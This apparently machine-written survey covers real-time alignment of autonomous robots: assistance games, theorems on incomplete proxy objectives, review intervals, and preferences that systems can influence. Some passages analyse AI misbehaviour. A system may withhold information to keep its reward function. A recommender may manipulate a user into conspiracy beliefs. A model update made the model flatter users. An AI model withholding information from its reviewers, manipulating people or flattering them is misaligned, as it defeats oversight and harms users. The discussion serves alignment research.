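# Real-time requirements for aligning autonomous systems with people during interaction

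## What it means to align a system in real time

An autonomous system, such as a household robot or a self-driving car, acts for long stretches without instructions. Aligning it means making its behaviour serve what the people around it want. Designers can try to align it before it starts operating, or they can build it to learn people's wishes while it works beside them. Learning during interaction brings time pressure, because a correction helps only if the system changes its behaviour before harm occurs.

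The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the difficulty in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960. He considered machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the information to step in before it is over, and warned that whoever uses such a machine had better be certain of having given it the right purpose. Two influential papers on alignment, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) and *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022), begin with this warning but replace the clause about speed with an ellipsis, so it reads as general advice to specify purposes carefully. In Wiener's full sentence, the purpose has to be right at the start if nobody will have time to fix it later. A wrong purpose does less damage when people can intervene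 in time.

Wiener's examples show that "fast" is relative. A driver may hit a wall before reacting to the sight of it. But Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does not run at electronic speed, but its losses build up faster than the owner learns of them. Wiener compared people in this position to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they get no feedback about where their limbs are. An off switch is little help to people who do not know when to press it. He added that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is slower.

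### The basic terms

People rarely want one thing from a machine. A household robot should be quick, but it should also keep coffee off the laptop and not wake the baby. The *value function* is the set of weights that a person gives to such goals. Yuan and colleagues write it as percentages that add up to 100, so that more weight on speed leaves less for everything else. In the simplest version an outcome is worth

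$$\sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $\phi_i$ measures how well the outcome meets goal $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight of that goal. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, use "value function" for something else: the total reward a system can expect from a given situation onward.)

*Offline alignment* fixes the system's objective from data or instructions that designers gathered before anyone used it. Because nobody can list everything a person cares about, this is normally a *proxy objective*, an incomplete stand-in for the real one. *Alignment during interaction*, or in situ alignment, means inferring and updating the objective from a person's feedback while the task is under way. That feedback is often a *correction*, which is a push, word or command that changes what the system is doing. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to individual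 users, makes much the same distinction and counts updates between interactions as offline. By that standard, a robot that retrains every night on the day's complaints is still offline, and its mistakes persist until morning.

*Latency* is the delay between an event, such as a correction, and the system's response to it. A *deadline* is the time by which the response must arrive to be useful. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full mug and will pass over a laptop in two seconds. If the owner needs one second to notice and push the arm aside, the robot has one second to interpret the push, plan another path and start along it. If passing over the laptop counts as a failure, this deadline is *hard*. If the owner had only wanted a shorter route to the table, a late response would have wasted a few moments, and the deadline would have been *soft*.

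The remaining constraint is *feedback bandwidth*, the amount of information people can convey about their wishes per second or per exchange. For example, if four goals are weighted in steps of ten percentage points, there are 286 ways to divide 100% among them. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and $\log_2 286 \approx 8.2$, so even ideally chosen questions can take nine answers to identify the right division, which few owners would tolerate for a simple request such as a cup of coffee.

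### Models of a person whose wishes are unknown

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers, from a record of someone's behaviour, the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using it for alignment. The first is that the robot adopts the person's reward as its own. A robot that watches people on weekday mornings can infer that they want coffee, but it should not then try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

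The other, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes people act as efficiently as they would if no robot were watching, and efficient behaviour can be a poor way to teach. In a navigation example, an expert's demonstration taught the robot little beyond where the highest reward was. A demonstration designed to teach visited both areas of high reward and gave the robot a better estimate of the whole reward function. How much a person conveys in one exchange therefore depends partly on whether they are trying to teach.

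Their alternative is the *assistance game*, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Human and robot act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the two players' actions, and $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Only the human observes $\theta$. Because both players gain from the same outcomes, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without any separate rule that tells them to.

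A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is a model of step-by-step decision-making when part of the situation is hidden. The decision-maker holds a probability distribution over the hidden part, called its *belief*, and revises it after each observation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every assistance game reduces to a POMDP whose hidden part includes $\theta$. They also showed that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. A robot that must act quickly can therefore keep its current belief and discard the record of past exchanges. To save more computation, designers can replace the belief with a *point estimate*, a single best guess of the value function.

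To revise its belief, the robot needs some account of how wishes lead to actions. The usual one is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, in which people choose an option with a probability that rises exponentially with its value to them:

$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(a;\theta)}$$

Here $Q(a;\theta)$ is the value of option $a$ to someone with wishes $\theta$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably that person picks the best option. In the mug example, suppose the robot is initially undecided between an owner who minds coffee near electronics and one who cares only about speed. Pushing the arm aside is worth 2 units more than leaving it alone to the first owner, and 1 unit less to the second. With $\beta = 1$, the first owner would push with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.27. By Bayes' rule, one push raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 77%, and a second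 push in similar circumstances raises it to 91%. The model allows for mistakes, so no single correction makes the robot certain.

The assistance game assumes that the parameter $\theta$ is static, which makes it poorly suited to long interactions. It covers a person whose wishes the robot does not yet know, but not one who changes their mind partway through.

### Two senses of "real time"

Researchers use "real time" in two senses. To a control engineer, it means responding within a deadline of milliseconds or seconds, after which even a correct response may be worthless. In much alignment research, it means learning within one task from a handful of exchanges, without a large dataset collected beforehand. Yuan and colleagues use the term in the second sense for their Scout Exploration Game, a turn-based game in which simulated robots propose moves and a person accepts or rejects them.

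A system can have either property without the other. A robot arm may yield to a push within five milliseconds and then swing back to its old path, having learnt nothing. A program may work out someone's priorities from three answers but take a minute over each, which is tolerable in a turn-based game but useless when a robot is already moving a mug. A turn-based experiment can show that a few exchanges are enough, but not that the learner would have kept up with a moving arm. A control loop that never misses a deadline may still be pursuing the wrong objective.

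### One loop in a household robot

Robots of this kind now exist, though they are far from dependable. The Californian company Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoid robots had completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). A model that Figure trained without its dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Some of the failures were presumably failures of skill, such as a badly folded towel, which knowing the owner's wishes would not fix, but an owner would still find plenty to correct.

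Suppose such a robot is bringing coffee to a desk. It senses the room and acts, heading for the desk by the shortest path. The owner gives feedback: "Not over the laptop." The robot has to infer whether the remark applies to this laptop, all electronics, or only full mugs, and then replan its route. Then it explains, perhaps by announcing that it will keep drinks away from electronics from now on, and the owner can object if that is too broad. The explanation supplies the report that Wiener's ataxia patient lacks. In the loop that Yuan and colleagues describe, the robot explains earlier, when it proposes an action, so that the person can object before it moves.

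The stages of this loop run at very different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026) describes a control system with three layers. The lowest handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The middle layer turns camera images, touch and joint positions into movement targets for the whole body 200 times a second. The top layer interprets scenes and language and puts behaviours in order. Figure says this layer reasons slowly but gives no rate. The corresponding layer in the previous generation, introduced in Figure's *Helix* (February 2025), ran 7 to 9 times a second.

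In the second it takes the owner to notice the mug and react, the lowest layer issues about a thousand commands, too many for anyone to approve one at a time. A person can realistically change only the goal that the top layer passes down, and the layers below must keep the robot upright and the mug level in the meantime.

In this arrangement, spoken corrections enter at the top, where the system can interpret them, but a corrective push registers first at the bottom, in a controller built to keep the body steady. Unless designers give the push a route upward, that controller is likely to treat it as a disturbance and cancel it.

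Figure's published evidence concerns motor control. In its main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 separate actions. No human intervened, so the demonstration did not test alignment during interaction. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, so the demonstration is also weak evidence of reliability.

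Over longer timescales, both the surroundings and people's wishes change. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports a study in which people typed corrections to a robot arm until it followed a preset preference, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A correction could realign the arm at once, but later changes in its surroundings could expose new misalignments even though the preference had stayed the same. *CarryOn* (2026) covers preferences that change. Its robot made sandwiches from toast, lettuce and ham, remembered what users had said in earlier conversations, and had to adjust when they revised it. It followed the revised preferences in 20 of 24 subtasks. The sample is too small to establish a failure rate, but it shows that remembering a preference and replacing it are separate requirements for the robot's memory.

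### Alignment as an ongoing process

If wishes and circumstances keep changing, a designer cannot finish aligning a system. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) reached this view in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that puts abstract values into practice in varied contexts, while coping with the cognitive limits of both sides and with conflicts between groups. The process has two parts that feed into each other. In the first, people and machines identify values and turn them into something that can guide decisions. In the second, *calibration*, they detect and correct misalignment. The review found that the literature had neglected calibration, the part that alignment during interaction most depends on.

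*Value dynamism* is the review's term for changes in values and the time scales on which they occur. The fastest changes come from context. A care robot may need to switch priorities in the time it takes to go from a patient's room to one where a nurse is waiting. People also revise their own goals. Someone who once wanted a social media feed to entertain them may later want to protect their mental health, and a recommender that keeps entertaining them becomes misaligned even though its code has not changed. Shifts across a whole society are the slowest, taking years or centuries. The review's example is duelling, once an accepted response to an insult and now a crime in many countries. A system could reasonably leave societal shifts to its replacement, provided people can still replace it, but the care robot has to adapt while it is working.

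These conclusions come from a thematic analysis. McKinlay and colleagues searched the Scopus database for English-language computer science papers up to November 2023 and found 734. Screening left 128, and the bibliographies of those supplied another 44. A single coder labelled passages in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of all 172, then worked through 85 in full, and the team grouped the labels into six themes. Because only one person coded the papers, the review can't show whether a second reader would have drawn the same themes from the same passages. Scopus leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences, and the reviewers describe their perspective as dominantly Western. The search also predates most of the work on aligning large language models, although the reviewers judge that the later papers they have seen raise the same problems.

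A review of this kind can establish how researchers describe alignment, but not how often people's values shift or whether a system that keeps learning serves them better than one with a well-chosen fixed objective. The underlying papers provide limited evidence on these questions, because most of their evaluations use simulations or proofs, and few test whether people and machines end up aligned when they interact. McKinlay and colleagues leave open how often a system's objective needs checking. The time between two occasions on which a person can change the objective or stop the system is called the *review interval*, and theorists have worked out conditions on it in idealised models.

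## Theoretical results on why a fixed objective fails and how often it needs updating

The main theoretical result on review intervals comes from a model of a robot that gradually changes the world to suit an incomplete objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world by $L$ numbers called attributes, each measuring something a person cares about. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. Limited resources impose a constraint $C(s) \le 0$ on the state $s$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. Once all the resources are in use, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

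The robot receives a proxy objective that covers only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. It then changes the state continuously until the proxy is as high as possible. The model does not specify the optimisation method, so the results apply to both simple and sophisticated optimisers.

One example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. In the simulation, utility rose for a while, levelled off and then dropped quickly. Every other pair of attributes also eventually led to a loss of utility.

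### When a fixed proxy does harm

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if the state settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lower bound. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. This need not be a disaster, since the lower bound may be tolerable.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which optimising a fixed proxy that omits an attribute can reduce utility without limit. For any level of utility $u$, consider the set of feasible states worth at least $u$. Suppose this set is *compact* for every $u$, which here means roughly that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or worth less than $u$. Then optimising any such proxy eventually drives utility to $u$ or below, however low $u$ is, provided that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if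 the set is not compact for some $u$, the robot can maximise some incomplete proxy without this collapse.

The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy score among those worth at least $u$, which exists because the set of such states is compact. From that state, the robot can lower the omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This raises the score above that of every state worth at least $u$, so the new state must be worth less than $u$. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore leave the acceptable region. Compactness is a natural assumption when each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility than the last.

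It is disputed how much this result proves about real proxies. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that it depends on how low each valued quantity can fall. In his example, a person values happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ equally, so utility is $x + y$, subject to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and neither can fall below zero. A robot that maximises happiness alone ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero, for a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with utility 6, but a slight gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with utility 4. If beauty could fall to −10, the same robot would end at a utility of about −5.7 and both people would be far worse off.

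Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can plainly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. The first objection seems right, because Theorem 2 supports a warning about omitted attributes that can fall a long way but doesn't establish that every incomplete objective leaves people worse off.

 The theorem also concerns where the state ends up, however long that takes, so it puts no date on the damage.

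Even a proxy that counts every attribute can trade them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind. In its restaurant robot example, the attributes are the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and some proxies that rise with both are highest where there is no satisfaction left. In general, some proxy of this kind will push the person's utility down to $\eta$ or less if and only if that utility is $\eta$ or less in at least one state where no attribute can rise without another falling.

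Cross and colleagues also show that a proxy can agree closely with a person's values almost everywhere and still be catastrophic if it has a narrow spike at the worst possible state. They admit that such a proxy is contrived. They prove that bad proxies exist, but do not give the probability that training would produce one.

### A worked example with a clock

A smaller version of the recommender shows how timing affects the outcome. Let utility be $x + y$, where the attributes $x$ and $y$ are nonnegative and $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$. The state starts at $x = 2$, $y = 9.80$, which uses all the resources. The proxy is $x$ alone, and the robot raises it by one unit per second, moving along the boundary so that it wastes no resources.

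| Time at 1 unit a second | Time at 10 units a second | $x$ | $y$ | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 s | 2.00 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 3.00 s | 0.30 s | 5.00 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 5.07 s | 0.51 s | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 7.00 s | 0.70 s | 9.00 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 7.80 s | 0.78 s | 9.80 | 2.00 | 11.80 |
| 8.00 s | 0.80 s | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

Optimizing the incomplete proxy benefits the person for the first five seconds. Over the next 2.73 seconds the robot undoes the whole gain, and in the last fifth of a second the person loses another 1.80 units. The proxy rises at a constant rate throughout, so anyone who monitors only $x$ can't detect the loss.

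At ten times the speed, utility peaks after 0.51 seconds and returns to its starting value after 0.78 seconds. The owner in the mug example, who needed a second to notice and react, would be too late to preserve any of the gain. Adding $y$ to the proxy helps only if its weight is roughly right. With less than about a fifth of the proper weight, the robot still ends below 11.80.

### The review-interval condition

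Suppose the person can inspect the state every $\delta$ seconds and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees nothing, because a wasteful robot could destroy any amount of $y$ to gain a little $x$. The safest plan with such a robot is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume *efficient* optimisation, in which the robot lowers an attribute missing from its proxy only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy.

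The person also needs a rule for choosing the proxy. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

or roughly the utility that one more unit of resources would buy if the robot spent it on attribute $i$. At the start of the worked example, $x$ is scarce and its sensitivity is 4.9 times that of $y$. Theorem 3 says that if the proxy consists of the $J$ most sensitive attributes, valued as the person values them while everything else stays at its present level, then there is a neighbourhood around the current state in which any efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

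Proposition 4 expresses this as a condition on the time $\delta$ between reviews. If the state never moves faster than $\varepsilon$, it travels at most $\varepsilon\delta$ between reviews. As long as every state within that distance lies inside the safe neighbourhood, the person is better off at the end of each interval than at the last review. A robot that works ten times faster therefore needs reviews ten times as often.

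The relevant speed is that of the whole state. In the example, $y$ has to fall as $x$ rises, so the state moves at 1.02 units a second initially and 1.75 after 6.2 seconds. The starting point and the break-even point are 11.0 units apart, and 6.2 seconds at 1.75 units a second would cover only 10.8, so Proposition 4 certifies a review interval of 6.2 seconds. The person actually breaks even somewhat later, at 7.80 seconds. Proposition 4 doesn't certify that the review comes at the best moment, which is earlier, at 5.07 seconds.

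An interval that is safe at the start may be too long later. If a person reviews the slower robot every three seconds, the state after six seconds is (8, 6), worth 14.00. By then $y$ has become the more sensitive attribute, so the person makes it the new proxy. The robot now raises $y$ by one unit a second and overshoots in the other direction, reaching (4.36, 9), worth 13.36, at the next review. The safe interval from (8, 6) was two seconds, and it shrinks towards zero as the attributes come into balance. Near the optimum, the person has to review more often, slow the robot down or stop it before the value falls.

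The condition makes strong assumptions about the person, who must see the whole state at each review, know which attributes matter most at that moment, express the trade-offs among them correctly and respond instantly. If the person takes $r$ seconds to respond, the state can travel up to $\varepsilon(\delta + r)$, so reaction time uses up part of the safe distance. The condition also assumes that the robot doesn't obstruct the change of objective. Nobody can measure the safe neighbourhood of a household robot, so the condition can't supply a review interval for one. It does show why no single interval would suit both a slow machine and a fast one.

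Reviews also take time and attention, which the model leaves out. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) treats alignment error as a random walk that accumulates while an AI system drafts work, and schedules a fixed number of human reviews to limit it. The gaps between reviews need not be equal. The reviewer should step in earlier if long drafts are hard to inspect, but can catch more of the accumulated error by reviewing later if inspection is easy. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) makes the related point that some changes in the world aren't worth updating the system for when each update uses resources.

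### Why objectives stay incomplete

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions with contracts and argue that designers can't write a complete objective. A complete contract would specify what each party owes in every possible circumstance. Real contracts don't, even when they look finished. For example, an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what each party owes if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

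Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody thought of the circumstance, others because covering it would cost too much or because no court could verify whether it had occurred. Reward functions have similar gaps, some of them because engineers don't know how to make a system learn a particular goal. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to large language models, for which a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

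Parties sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. This is the closest parallel to alignment during interaction, but it is only a reason to update the objective at some point, which a yearly renegotiation would do. Courts and customs can also fill gaps in a contract with terms that everyone takes for granted, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill gaps in their objectives in the same way. A robot that had learnt the ordinary rule about drinks and electronics would need no correction over the laptop. It would still need live feedback to learn anything specific to this owner or this moment.

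Renegotiation is also risky because a system that predicts a change to its reward function may withhold information to keep the current one. The person would then base each review on misleading evidence.

### Learning the objective while acting on it

In reward learning, a system first learns a reward function from people and then optimises it. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. An assistance game merges the two phases, so the machine chooses its questions and its actions together. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which draws on earlier work by Fern, Hadfield-Menell, Shah and their colleagues, argues that assistance games handle uncertainty about the user's goal and the back-and-forth of real assistance better than RLHF does.

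A robot has to make its owner a hot drink but doesn't know whether to make tea or coffee. The owner is on the phone and will answer in two minutes, and the water takes three minutes to boil. If the robot must learn the objective before acting, it will have boiling water after five minutes, but if it can plan for the answer, it will boil the water while it waits and have it ready after three. A robot that plans this way can also skip questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does, which conserves the limited feedback a person can give.

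Assistance loses this advantage if the owner stated a preference before the task began, and it requires solving a much harder planning problem. The case for it is therefore strongest when information arrives during the task and some useful work doesn't depend on that information.

Information can arrive late because people may still be finding out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this with a set of options whose average rewards the person doesn't know in advance. In each round, the person asks for an option, the robot decides which one to provide, and the person experiences the reward. The robot sees the requests but not the rewards.

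If the person already knows which option is best and asks for it most often, the robot can provide whichever option the person has requested most. Its expected total loss is then finite, however long the interaction lasts. With two options, if the person asks for the better one 90% of the time, the robot makes at most 2.5 wrong choices on average. If the person asks for it 60% of the time, the bound rises to about 50.

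The same rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose the usual coffee is good on half of all mornings and a new blend would be good on 70%. The first cup of the new blend is bad, so the owner goes back to the usual one, and the robot treats each later request as a considered preference. Neither tries the new blend again. Chan and colleagues proved that this lock-in can happen with positive probability. They also proved that a robot can avoid it by making sure the person samples every option from time to time, provided the person mostly asks for whatever has been best so far.

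A person who learns badly alone can be easier to help than one who learns well. One simple strategy is to repeat a choice after a good outcome and switch after a bad one. A person who does this never settles on the best option, but the robot can tell from each request exactly how the last one turned out. If rewards are only good or bad, the robot can then do as well as if it had observed them directly.

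*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) examines what an observer can infer from people whose average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero over time. The observer can predict a good action by copying the person's latest one. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the whole reward function, because someone who has settled on a favourite stops revealing how much worse the alternatives are. This matters when the favourite runs out and a robot has to choose a substitute. An accurate estimate is more achievable if the person keeps making Boltzmann-rational choices, because their occasional second choices show how the options compare.

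### The case for offline alignment

Frequent review is one protection in the fixed-proxy model, and holding every unmentioned attribute constant is another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot does this, and its proxy correctly measures how the other attributes affect utility at those fixed levels, then any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. In the worked example, a robot that starts at (2, 6) has spare resources, so it can raise $x$ to 8 without changing $y$. This takes utility from 8 to 14 with no review. From the original start at (2, 9.80), the same robot can't move, because raising $x$ would require lowering $y$.

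Designers would also have to tell the robot which attributes to leave alone, which is hard to do for attributes nobody thought to mention. Practical methods instead penalise change to the world as a whole. The two remedies work best together. If the person repeatedly selects the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot trades only between those, then in the model the world is guaranteed to converge to the best possible state.

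A cruder limit can work too. A timer that stops the original robot after four seconds leaves utility at 14.00, close to the peak, provided the designer knew how fast the robot would run. Cross and colleagues suggest *quantilizers*, systems that pick an action from some top fraction of the options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. These make extreme outcomes less likely without anyone monitoring the system.

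Good prior knowledge also reduces the need for live learning. Picking out one of 286 divisions of weight takes 8.2 bits if all are equally likely. If earlier data make one division 90% likely and the rest equally likely, the average uncertainty is only 1.3 bits. Most owners would then need at most a quick confirmation. A system that never asked would serve the remaining tenth badly, and correction during use matters most for them.

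Another argument for a fixed objective is that engineers test a system before release, and if it then changes in use, the version they tested no longer exists. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that safeguards on single updates do not safeguard a series of them. Each new version of a program can score better on a benchmark with a time limit while its true performance falls. For example, a program that solves ten tasks, three of them in time, might be replaced by one that solves nine, four of them in time. The proposed remedy is to re-evaluate occasionally with a longer time limit. OpenAI encountered this problem in practice in 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users.

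The objection is much weaker against a system that can change only a few numbers. If a robot adapts only the weights of four known goals, testers can try all 286 settings before release. The objection is strongest against systems that rewrite their own code or retrain a large network on whatever users say.

### Preferences that the system can change

A system that interacts with someone for long enough may change their wishes, whereas the results so far assume that it only discovers them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some anyway. To analyse such cases, they let the person's reward function change from step to step, partly in response to what the system does.

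An objective of serving people's current wishes at every moment can reward manipulation. In another example, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates conspiracy content, so the system loses 100 points the first time it shows him some. That exposure converts him, and each later one earns the system 100 points because he now likes the content. If the system plans at least three steps ahead, it gains more than it loses by converting him.

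Fixing the objective at the start doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will act to keep him one, even against his later wishes. Periodic retraining may not help, because at each review Bob will sincerely ask for more of what the system already gives him. This is a serious gap in the review-interval condition, which assumes that the reviewer's utility function doesn't change.

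Shorter planning horizons remove some opportunities for influence, since a system can't pursue a plan that extends beyond its horizon. But they can also cause the system to overlook delayed harms. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, whereas one with a longer horizon might account for users losing trust in it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a weakness in each.

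| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Can make influence pay |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The one they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
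| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no regard for later steps | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every one they could come to have, none of which may prefer inaction | Often permits only inaction |

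The danger depends on what the system optimises and for how long. A companion chatbot trained to maximise its user's satisfaction over months has a great deal of opportunity to change that person, while a coffee robot that updates a few weights and plans only to the end of its errand has little.

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, respond that influence is unavoidable and that designers should model it openly. Their proposed agent estimates a person's trust, expectations and comfort, and acts to improve them as well as to finish the task. For instance, it might slow down to regain a user's trust. They concede that any system that can improve these states can also worsen them, which they call *influential inseparability*.

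Their preliminary study supports only the premise that people's opinions of a robot respond to how it moves. Students drove a Boston Dynamics Spot robot competently or incompetently, as instructed, and observers who didn't know the instructions gave competence ratings that correlated with them at 0.69. The study didn't test whether people's values change.

The proposed agent is rewarded for how satisfied the person feels at the time, so it has much the same incentive as the recommender that converts Bob. Preventing it from acting on that incentive therefore depends mostly on the safeguards. Tsoi and colleagues suggest limiting how quickly an agent may change someone's trust and penalising any loss of autonomy, but leave developing both to future research.

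## Theoretical results on how much computation and communication alignment takes

A robot that learns its objective during a task has to plan while it is still unsure what the person wants, and the person has to convey enough information for the plan to improve. Both take time. Theorists have worked out how the required computation and communication grow with the number of possible objectives, mostly by studying the assistance game.

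### Planning when only the person knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reduction of the assistance game to a POMDP makes the game solvable with standard planning methods, but planning in the reduced problem takes a lot of computation. A single planner chooses for both players without access to the person's objective. For the person, it therefore has to choose a *decision rule*, which assigns an action to every objective the person might have, rather than a single next action.

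Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a cooking task. Human and robot each add one unit of an ingredient per turn, or nothing, and only the human knows whether the meal should be a sandwich or tomato soup. One decision rule is to add bread if the person wants a sandwich and tomatoes if the person wants soup. If the human has $|A^H|$ actions, the robot has $|A^R|$ and there are $|\Theta|$ possible objectives, the planner must consider

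$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|}\,|A^R|$$

joint actions at every step. With three actions each and two recipes, that is 27. With the 286 ways of dividing weight among four goals, it is about $10^{137}$.

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor by exploiting the person's full information. Planners of this kind work backwards from the end of the task. When the planner reaches a given step, it already has a candidate plan $\sigma$ for the robot, consisting of an action $a^R$ and a rule $v$ for how to continue after each thing the human might do. It also has the value $\alpha$ of each continuation. For a person with known wishes, it can therefore calculate what each human action would be worth:

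$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s') \mid s, a^H, a^R\right]$$

The state $s$ here includes the person's objective, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the states $s'$ that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. A rational person takes the action with the highest $Q_H$, so the planner can fill in that action and ignore the other decision rules. A *Bellman update* calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. The modified version is

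$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. With 286 objectives and three human actions, the planner now evaluates 858 combinations for each plan and each state of the world, and has only the robot's three actions to choose from. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal, because the maximum always keeps the person's best reply.

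The modified update also relaxes the original reduction's unrealistic assumption that the person never makes a mistake, without which that reduction doesn't give the best robot policy. In the modified update, the planner can replace the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by how likely each one is. The person can then be Boltzmann-rational or follow any other model in which action probabilities depend on the $Q_H$ values.

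Malik and colleagues timed both versions on cooking problems with two ingredients, using a computer with 16 GB of memory.

| Possible recipes | Joint actions before the change | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

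Adding ingredients slowed both versions far more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the standard update hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. A plan must include a continuation for every action the human might take, so the number of plans grows rapidly with the human's options. There are about 1.6 million possible three-move plans with two ingredients, which give each agent three actions, and 4.4 trillion with three ingredients. The planner discards most of these as it runs, but the modified update does not slow the growth.

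For larger problems, Malik and colleagues adapted POMCP, a planner that samples possible futures instead of enumerating them. With four ingredients and four recipes, where a correct meal earns a reward of 1, the adapted planner averaged 0.63 after 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP and 0.51 for a stronger competing planner. All three varied a lot between runs. With six or seven ingredients, only the adapted planner solved the problem within 30,000 samples. One of the problems they solved had about $10^{10}$ states, far fewer than a real kitchen would have.

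The optimal plans also used little communication. Once the robot has prepared the meat, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, while a person who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Adding bread would help make the sandwich, but bread goes into both meals, so it wouldn't show the robot which one the person wants. Waiting rules out soup. Pairs who followed this strategy always made the right meal, whereas a robot using inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time. But the strategy depends on the person using their actions as signals. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the human taught in this way. When the human acted as if alone, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time, or 40% if the human also made mistakes.

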